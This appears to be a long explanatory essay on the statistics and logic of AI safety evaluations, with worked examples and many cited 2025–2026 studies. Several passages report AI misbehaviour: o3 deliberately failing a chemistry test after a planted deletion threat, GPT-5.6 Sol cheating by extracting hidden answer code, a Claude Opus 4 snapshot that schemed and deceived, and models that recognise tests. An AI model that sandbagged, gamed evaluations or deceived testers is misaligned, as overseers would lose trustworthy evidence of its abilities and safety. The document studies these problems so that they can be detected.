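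The other way to estimate the rate of a rare failure is to make the failure more common and then extrapolate back. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) partly reversed the effect of safety training, measured the higher failure rate and estimated the original one from the slope. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled runs, though only on versions of a small model. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities before and after safety training, which outside evaluators often lack.

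### More tasks or more runs

Evaluators with a fixed budget can use many tasks once each or fewer tasks several times. Which is better depends on what they want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind.

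For an average over n questions with K runs each, the variance is roughly

B/n + W/(nK),

where B is how much the model's success rate varies between questions and W how much its results vary when it repeats the same question. Benchmark accuracy involves only the second term, because the questions are fixed, so enough repeated runs can make it as precise as anyone likes. Generalized accuracy involves both, and no number of repeats removes the first. The official wants to know about all the plants in the country, not just the copied one. Once the system's success rate on that copy is fairly clear, the money is better spent on building a second network.

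Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could truthfully report that one model in such a pair beat the other on those questions and still have no good evidence that it is better at science.

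They also fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, but for different reasons. They consistently did well on some word problems about tables and badly on others, whereas they were more likely to change their answer to the same formal logic question from one run to the next. It is therefore more useful to repeat runs on the logic questions and to add new questions about tables.

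Agents vary from run to run as well. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks, 60,000 runs in all. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always choose their most likely next word did not remove the variation. If the pass mark is 30% and an agent scores 29% on a single run, the evaluator has learned very little about whether the agent's average score would reach the pass mark.

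### Computing budget

Most evaluations stop an agent's run after a set number of tokens, sometimes when the agent may have been close to success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models with far higher token limits than usual. The models also received summaries of their earlier work when they ran out of memory, and had repeated chances to submit an answer.

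| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
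| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's starting budget was tiny, but its scores still did not improve with a bigger one, so a bigger budget does not help on every benchmark. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and has a margin of ±11 points.

In cyber security the effect is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest tasks first,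 and those are often the ones that matter most for safety.

An earlier joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), found that nearly all successes came within 2.5 million tokens and that doubling the limit barely helped. The difference is probably due to the models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports experiments the institute ran with Irregular, dates the change to models released since November 2025. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who justified a low limit with results from 2025 should check it again.

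Evaluators can justify a token budget by what an attacker could afford. With a budget of 50 million tokens, a run cost the institute about $10 on average, which an insider at a plant could easily pay. A state could pay for thousands of runs. Evaluators can also justify a budget by showing that performance has stopped rising, so a larger one would add nothing. The institute is working on "minimum informative budgets" of this kind. A third method is to calculate the cost per success at several budgets and find where it is lowest. This helps estimate what an attack costs, but an attacker who needs only one success against an important target may be willing to spend more.

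The institute kept a 2.5-million-token cap for its published trend, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The cap keeps results comparable, and without it the newest models did so well that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. These are good reasons to use the cap when charting progress, but a release decision also needs results at a larger token budget.

Large token budgets also leave less money for repeats. On one simulated network attack, AISI gave several models an average of 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 of up to 100 million. The upper limit on the success rate would be 18% if all 15 runs failed and 45% if all 5 failed. The larger budget is more likely to reveal a dangerous ability, but finding none would be less reassuring.

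### Number of attempts

Repeated runs make an estimate more precise, and they also let evaluators measure how often an agent succeeds when it can retry, as a real attacker often can. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and only 15.5% in all five. The rate of success in all five runs matters most to a company that wants a reliable programmer, while an official worried about an attacker who can retry would look at the share of tasks solved at least once.

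How much a retry helps depends on what the attacker learns from failure. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. An insider can usually see whether his code reached the server, so a test of lateral movement should give that feedback. Someone following a laboratory procedure might wait weeks to find out whether a step worked, so a test that gives instant feedback would overstate the danger.

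How many attempts an evaluation covers depends on whether an attacker loses his progress when he fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four stages that an evaluator tests separately, ten times each, without a success. Counting each try at a single stage as one attempt, they ask how many attempts an attacker could make while the evaluator can still say, with 97.5% confidence, that his chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends him back to the start, but 10 if he keeps his progress.

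For the official, this depends on how the plant responds. If staff wipe the infected machine after every alarm, the insider has to start again, but if his code survives unnoticed on one computer, he can continue from there. The calculation assumes that his chance of success at each stage is never higher than in the test, even if he has learned from earlier failures, and the test cannot show whether this is true.

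The evaluator should set the number of attempts before testing. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting the success rate after each attempt as well as the final rate, so that nobody can pick the most convenient number of attempts afterwards.

### Tools and safeguards

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and manages its memory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

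*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to contradict this, because in its experiment with three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in which runs succeeded. But most of the variation in pass-or-fail results comes from the tasks and from chance, and even the choice of model explained just 2.7%. If the agents solved about half the tasks, 0.3% would still allow a gap of about six percentage points between the best scaffold and the worst. One model also used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, a difference that could decide whether it finishes under a tight computing budget.

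Scaffolds may have a smaller effect on propensity and safeguard tests. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of six models and 62,808 results in which scaffolds made little difference to safety scores when the question format was the same.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends that evaluators judging a model try several scaffolds and report how much the conclusion changes, but it lets those judging a product use the scaffold it comes with. The official is deciding about a product, but the insider may be able to connect the model to his own tools. In that case, the suite should include at least one scaffold built for hacking.

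Whether evaluators should switch off a model's safeguards depends on the claim they are testing. With safeguards on, a model that can write malicious code but refuses gets the same score as one that cannot write it. A capability test therefore needs a version that does not refuse. For example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. To find out how well the released product resists misuse, evaluators should leave the safeguards on and give testers the time and skill they expect an attacker to have. If a suite reports results for only one of these settings, the official has to guess the results for the other.

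### Scoring rule

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much scoring can matter. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

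| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, although it may only have found a quicker way. Counting it as success treats a stolen answer as proof of the skill the task was supposed to measure. Excluding it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

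The threat can help to choose between the scoring rules. In a test of whether a model can do research, stealing the answer should not count as success. In the official's test, breaking into a part of the network that the designers forgot to close is much closer to what the insider wants, so scoring it as a failure could hide the danger. Someone should read those runs before deciding how to score them, and publish the result under each reasonable rule if the verdict depends on which one is used.

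Even a simple count requires a choice of unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which testers sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts, or 1,640 answers in all. Four prompts, or 1.2%, produced at least one answer worse than a fixed refusal. The report does not give the number of such answers, so readers cannot work out how often a user would see one.

When another AI model does the scoring, the evaluator would learn more by having people check a sample of the scores than by asking the model to score each item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

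### Pass mark

The capability threshold comes from the threat model, but evaluators still need a rule for deciding whether a result exceeds it. Suppose the AI system succeeds in 3 of the official's 50 runs. Its observed rate is 6%, below the 10% line, but the 95% upper limit is about 15%. The system passes if the official uses the observed rate and fails if the official uses the upper limit. Using the upper limit is safer and gives developers a reason to pay for more runs. Using the observed rate means a developer can benefit from running a small test and hoping to pass by chance.

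For a clean benchmark result, Kaur derives the required strength of evidence τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

Here L is how many times worse releasing an unsafe model is than delaying a safe one, and O₀ is the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. If L is 100 and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. That requires 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, about 9,200 for 0.1% and about 92,000 for 0.01%.

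To use the formula, the people who set the pass mark have to put numbers on their judgements, and the result is sensitive to those numbers. A developer that starts with odds of ten to one that its model is safe needs 458 prompts instead of 915 at the 1% rate. If the developer also chose the starting odds, its confidence in its own model has halved the number of prompts required.

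## From test results to a safety claim

Even if the AI system stays below the official's 10% line when judged by the upper limit, the official needs further premises to conclude that the system is safe to release.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the premises behind a common argument in developers' safety plans, that a model is safe to release because it failed the developer's tests of dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to defend each premise openly.

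### What the argument assumes

Besides the test result, the argument needs three premises:

1. **Coverage:** the evaluators have considered every route by which the model could cause serious harm.
2. **Proxy:** on each route, a model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous task either.
3. **Elicitation:** the evaluators have brought out the best performance that the model can give.

The official's suite fails on coverage because nobody thought to test for a technician following wrong advice about a pump. It may also fail on elicitation if the official stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens and an insider can pay for 50 million.

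Evaluators can easily get the proxy premise backwards. They can conclude that a model is safe because it failed the proxy task only if nobody could cause the harm without being able to do that task. Concluding that a model is dangerous because it succeeded requires instead that being able to do the task is enough to cause the harm. An insider who starts on an office computer and wants to wipe a server elsewhere has to move through the network, unless he can walk over to the server with a memory stick. In that case, a model that fails the official's test could still write the code for him to carry.

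Doubts about the premises add up. If the official is 95% sure of coverage and 90% sure of each of the other two premises, the doubts total 25%, and the official can conclude only that the system is at least 75% likely to be safe. The real probability may be higher, because a system can be safe even if a premise is false. An official who wants 99% from this argument alone needs the three doubts to total no more than 1%.

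### Why misuse is the easier case

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three premises for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to justify them for a model that causes harm on its own.

To assess misuse, evaluators have to find the routes that attackers would find. The official can hire people who have worked at plants and ask them how they would go about it, although a hostile state may still think of more. An autonomous model might notice a route that no human has thought of. The proxy premise has the same weakness. Evaluators who understand the crime as well as the criminals do can identify the steps that no person can skip, but a model might reach the same end without those steps, in a way no human would.

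Evaluators can give themselves an advantage over attackers in eliciting dangerous capabilities. They can test a version of the model without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task, while the public can only use the finished product through a service that the developer monitors. If evaluators fail even with these advantages, attackers will probably fail too. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if somebody steals them. Attackers can then retrain the model themselves and keep improving their methods for years after the evaluation.

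When evaluators test an autonomous model, they have to get close to the limit of what it can do, rather than just outdo a human attacker. The model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed the test. Because the researchers had planted the motive, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often one would do so unprompted.

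According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it intends to keep parallel lines of argument for safety. One partial check on whether a low score reflects a lack of ability is to train the model on tasks like those in the suite. If its score stays low even then, it probably lacks the ability, unless it can also resist the training.

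In practice, developers have often left the argument incomplete even for misuse. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's models often score well, especially in biology and cyber security, and that the companies usually don't explain why such results indicate safety. For example, OpenAI concluded in its report on o3 that the model would not meaningfully help novices create biological threats. But o3 did well on one of the four biology tests in the report and matched or beat human experts on the other three, so OpenAI could not argue that the model was safe because it had failed the tests. The report gave no other argument, and OpenAI did not specify what result would have changed its mind.

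### Predicting the next model

Developers also need to assess the risks of models they haven't built yet, because a model may be unsafe even to create. Somebody could steal it, or it could break out of its test environment. The usual plan is to watch for a precursor, a milder capability that should appear before the dangerous one, and to stop when a model shows it. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven premises behind this plan.

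| Premise | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered every threat relevant to the next models | Perhaps justifiable for misuse one day; not feasible for autonomous AI |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor | As difficult as for existing models |
| No model can gain the dangerous capability without the precursor | Not rigorously justifiable at present |
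| The evaluators bring out the precursor fully | As difficult as for existing models |
| The precursor appears early enough for evaluators to catch it | Not robustly justifiable, because nobody can predict the gap |
| The evaluators track everything that raises capability | Perhaps feasible if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on this information are accurate | Needs a track record, which doesn't exist yet |

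Evaluators can be fairly confident that some precursors will appear before the dangerous capability. For example, a model will very likely manage basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. It is harder to predict how much more computing power the model's training will need to get from one to the other. Suppose evaluators run their tests each time training compute doubles, and the dangerous capability appears after a 50% increase in compute from the point where the precursor appeared. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, measured on a logarithmic scale, a test falls inside the gap with probability ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 58%. In the remaining cases, the evaluators would discover the precursor and the dangerous capability at the same time. Testing at every 50% increase would prevent this, but evaluators would need to know the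 size of the gap to choose that interval.

Forecasts have nevertheless influenced real decisions. When cheating spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied partly on the general trend to place the model below OpenAI's critical threshold. A trend is better than nothing, but it would miss a sudden jump in ability. Barnett and Thiergart add that there may be few model generations left to build a track record before models become dangerous.

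### Should an unjustified premise stop development?

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish a list of their premises and justify each one, leaving out anything that would alert attackers to new threats. Independent experts would review the list. Development would stop if the tests showed too much danger or if the developer's list was missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the premises would have to hold "with very high probability".

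Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can justify the premises about autonomous harm. If they are right, no high-risk system whose developer relies on such tests could pass, and the proposed disclosure requirement would work as a moratorium.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a general case against stopping in a November 2026 essay, though he was not responding to Barnett and Thiergart. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

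The point about authoritarian states is serious because a national law would not bind foreign developers. But it is a reason to accept more risk, not evidence that a model is safe. A government persuaded by it should approve the model as a risk worth taking, without claiming that tests have shown the model to be harmless. In believing that safe AI is possible, Amodei assumes much of what Barnett and Thiergart dispute. His point about benefits does reveal a gap in their paper, since they do not weigh what would be lost in a halt.

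The rule would also be hard to apply, because experts disagree about how likely the premises are, and Barnett and Thiergart don't explain how a reviewer would establish "very high probability". A developer facing a shutdown would have a strong incentive to write confident justifications and to hire people who agree with them. The disclosure requirement would be useful even without the halt, because it would let a regulator see which premise a developer's case depends on. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluations to continue even when the premises are unjustified, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

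Amodei's own proposal would give regulators similar powers. As Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could then block training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Doubt is enough to stop the work under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, whereas Amodei's requires the regulator to judge that the risk is too high, which is hard when the tests are uninformative. The two rules become similar if the regulator may treat an unjustified premise as an unacceptable risk.

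Companies can also slow down on their own. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But voluntary commitments are easy to withdraw. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post, cites policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's promise to slow or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

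### Construct validity

The proxy premise is a demanding version of an old problem in psychology. Nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so psychologists write tests and then have to show that the tests measure those traits. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A virology quiz has more of it if its questions cover the whole job of growing a virus and if people with high scores go on to do better in a laboratory. Scores that mostly reflect how well someone reads English would reduce it.

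In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024. They narrowed these by keyword to 2,189, used GPT-4o mini to cut them to 522, and had 29 expert reviewers read those, who kept 445.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Between 27% and 39% took at least some of their questions from whatever was readily available. The exact figure is unclear because Bean and colleagues describe the 27%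 in one place as the total and in another as an addition to the 12.3% that took all their questions this way.

Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a language model's score does not predict how it will handle larger numbers, where such models struggle.

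They make eight recommendations, which fit the official's test as follows.

| Recommendation | In the official's test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Specify what counts as lateral movement and which forms the test omits |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check that the system isn't failing because it formats its commands wrongly |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Sample from the country's plants instead of copying the nearest one |
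| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain any changes to a network taken from an old hacking competition |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some networks secret, and check whether the system saw the others in training |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the margin of error and justify the number of runs |
| Analyse the errors | Read failed runs to see whether hacking or something else went wrong |
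| Justify construct validity | Explain why success on the copy is evidence about attacks on real plants |

The percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out tests that companies or government institutes never submitted to a conference, including many that inform release decisions. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, but these often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". If two teams define harmlessness differently, their benchmarks can give opposite results for the same model without either team having made a mistake.

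It is harder to base a safety claim on test results when the model works as an agent. The common safety questionnaires describe a hypothetical situation in a few lines, often offer fixed answers, and record a single reply. A model asked whether it would use a colleague's password without permission can choose "no". An agent might find the password among hundreds of irrelevant files, partway through a long task that it can't finish without using it. It has no list of answers to choose from, and it may never treat using the password as a moral question. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark gets somewhat closer to these conditions by having the model play text adventure games, but the model still picks from written options in an invented story. Questionnaires may be a valid test of how models answer questions about ethics, but to use them as evidence about agents, evaluators would have to show that the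 answers predict what agents do.

### Checking a proxy in the laboratory

Biology is a rare case where a proxy can be compared with something closer to the harm. The best models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability helps novices do laboratory work.

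They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: using a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

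The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models lowering a beginner's chance of success from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. With so few successes, the trial would have needed at least 250 people in each group to reliably detect even a doubling.

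Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks in an analysis devised after seeing the data, and estimated that performance on a typical task improved by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. DNA assembly went badly partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

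The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score is not enough to show that a model is dangerous. It also suggests that OpenAI may have been right about o3, even though its report didn't support the conclusion. But the trial does not test Barnett and Thiergart's proxy premise, which concerns models that fail such tests. A chatbot that did badly on a written quiz might still help a beginner by interpreting a photograph of a contaminated dish. About 60% of the volunteers with language models uploaded images, although those who uploaded more were no better at growing cells.

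The result will also go out of date quickly. It covers mid-2025 models used by beginners with four hours of training in how to use them. Developers have released much stronger models since, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks or find a skilled partner. A developer who cites the trial for a newer model needs a reason to think that the extra ability makes no difference in the lab. The cheapest way to test this might be to repeat only the cell-culture task, where enough people succeed for the trial to detect an effect.

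### A developer's account of a sound test

Anthropic admitted in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing suites were limited as indicators of capability or safety. On 13 November 2026 it published recommendations for building stronger ones. Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

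Much of the advice concerns construct validity. Anthropic wants safety tests to measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, and counting refusals does this poorly. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score while failing people in crisis. Evaluators should therefore count harmful help and needless refusals separately, as Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also requires. They need psychologists or biologists, as well as measurement specialists, to decide what a good answer looks like.

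Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as a plan to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals the aim. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and adapt to the answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

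That scoring rule is sensible for a single conversation but makes the results depend on length. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model fails about 5% of five-turn conversations and 26% of thirty-turn ones. Evaluators therefore have to keep the length the same when they compare two models, and they need to know how long real users' conversations are to predict failures among those users. The results also depend on the simulated user, since a clumsy one may never reach the dangerous question.

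Anthropic advises checking AI graders against human experts, because the graders may favour long answers or pass a harmful answer that comes with a warning. It also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. If a new model scores better after extra safety training, for example, the improvement may come from the training or from a change in the wording of the questions. Evaluators can find out which only by varying the training and holding everything else fixed.

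Anthropic puts three steps first: define the measurement before testing, validate AI graders against people, and report uncertainty. These would fix many of the weaknesses that Bean and colleagues found. They do much less to address coverage or sandbagging, so a developer could follow all three and still have no case that an autonomous model is safe. They also don't prevent a developer from training the model until it passes the tests.

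### When the developer trains until the model passes

Developers usually test many snapshots of a model during training and use the results to decide what to fix. If they stop when a snapshot passes and release that one, the released model will have passed whether or not it is safe, so the pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety the more tries the developer had. Suppose a safe model passes a suite 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass on a single try multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If the developer instead tests up to ten snapshots and keeps the first that passes, and the tries are independent, an unsafe line of models has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing a pass, and a safe one almost certainly will. A pass then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Real snapshots resemble each other, so ten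 of them give fewer than ten independent chances. But a developer who trains on the failures raises the chance of a pass with each round, whether or not the underlying problem goes away.

Two kinds of unsafe model could pass the suite. One has learned to behave well in the situations the suite contains but would misbehave in others. The other recognises the tests and behaves well until release. Training may also have fixed the fault, as the developer hopes. If the same tests guided the training, the developer can't tell from a pass which of the three has happened.

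In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic against deploying it even internally. Anthropic released a later version that Apollo had not tested, and believed that Apollo's tests would have given more reassuring results on it. That may well be true, but Anthropic had also selected the final version for looking better.

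Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment have given several answers to this objection. They did not intend it as a safety case, and thought the main argument for release was that the model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. They mostly searched for inputs that would make the model misbehave, so it could not simply learn a fixed list of cases. They had also watched earlier snapshots and models, and expected a deceptive one to have slipped up at some point. When the results of one test had influenced training, they gave more weight to other tests.

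The first answer is fair, but it relies on Barnett and Thiergart's premises about capability, and it will stop working as models become more capable. Adaptive searching helps for longer than a fixed list does, but a developer who keeps training until the searchers find nothing will eventually select for a model whose failures they can't find. The history of earlier snapshots is better evidence because the developer did not select those snapshots for passing. Outsiders can use that evidence if the developer publishes the failures along with the final pass.

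The most direct remedy is a held-out test, which plays no part in training and which the developer runs only on the final version. In the example above, a held-out suite would restore the factor of 4.75. Bean and colleagues recommend held-out questions for a related reason, to detect whether a model has seen the answers. If the model fails, however, the developer will try to fix the problem and test again, so the test then influences training. Each failure makes the test less informative, so a developer needs several sealed sets, or an outside body that keeps the questions and reports only pass or fail. Anthropic's staff acknowledged that they had not kept any tests strictly separate until the end.

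Held-out tests catch a model that has learned the suite, but a model that recognises tests in general will recognise new ones too. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that a suite would catch such a model: evaluators can check whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests find it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a January 2026 study of the second kind, in which the company's pre-release audit could catch models trained as overt saboteurs. Overt saboteurs are the easiest kind to catch, however, and the worry is about models that hide their aims. Redwood concludes that neither current capability tests nor exercises with planted faults strongly support the claim that a suite would catch a misaligned model. A harder and more informative check would be to repeat the January study with saboteurs trained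 to behave well whenever they suspect they are being tested.

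## Controlled tests and tests of deployed models

The official's test on a copy of a plant's network is a controlled test, because the evaluator builds the environment and limits what can happen in it. A deployed-model test measures a released system with real users, tools or traffic. For example, if the official allows the AI system onto the market, the company that sells it could read a sample of customers' conversations each week for signs of attacks.

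### How the two kinds differ

The environment in a controlled test always differs somewhat from a real one. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network, which it had hardened with specialist help, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists how the network differed from a real one. It had automated protection on its computers but no staff to respond to an attack, AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All three made the attack easier, but the network also lacked the old, half-forgotten machines that help real attackers. An evaluator can list such differences and try to correct for them. A deployed-model test needs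 no such correction, but nobody can repeat it exactly because real networks change during the test.

In a controlled test, the evaluator also chooses the requests. They can focus on questions that one customer in a million would ask, which is an efficient way to study those questions but doesn't show how common they are. Customers of a deployed model send whatever they like, including requests that no designer thought of, and they misread answers and ask again.

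The system being tested may also differ. A controlled test can use the model alone or remove one protection at a time, while customers get a product with filters, hidden instructions and monitoring. If that product never gives a customer working attack code, this may be because nobody has asked for it.

Evaluators often test a version that the developer changes before release. The product also keeps changing after release, so even last month's results from testing a deployed model may not apply to the current version.

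Models can often recognise a controlled test from its format and may act differently when they do. Real traffic has far fewer features that suggest a test.

In a controlled test, the evaluator can read the whole run and check the result, such as whether a server was still working at the end. Once a model is deployed, the company that sells it sees a customer's conversation but usually not what the customer does with the answer, and an outside evaluator may not even see the conversation.

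Finally, volunteers in a trial know that they are taking part, whereas customers have usually agreed only to the terms of service, and people who drink water from a treatment plant haven't agreed to anything. A controlled test should put no outsiders at risk, but one that AISI ran with open internet access in July 2026 reached real people and organisations.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

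Suppose people send a chatbot a million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them asks whether it is safe to take two particular medicines together when it is not. In a controlled test, the chatbot wrongly reassures the user 5% of the time. The expected number of failures is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 = 5 a day.

A monitor that catches half of them would show two or three.

| Figure | Value | Source |
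|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on these requests | 5% | Controlled test |
| Requests a day | 1 million | Usage records of the released product |
| Share that are of this type | 1 in 10,000 | Sample of real traffic |
| Expected failures a day | 5 | Calculation from the figures above |
| Share of failures that the monitor catches | Half | Controlled test of the monitor on known failures |
| Failures that the monitor shows each day | 2 or 3 | Deployed-model test |

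The developer can't predict from the controlled test alone whether to expect five failures a day or five a year. Two or three reports from the monitor could mean either that the chatbot nearly always answers correctly or that hardly anyone asks, and the developer can't determine which without other evidence.

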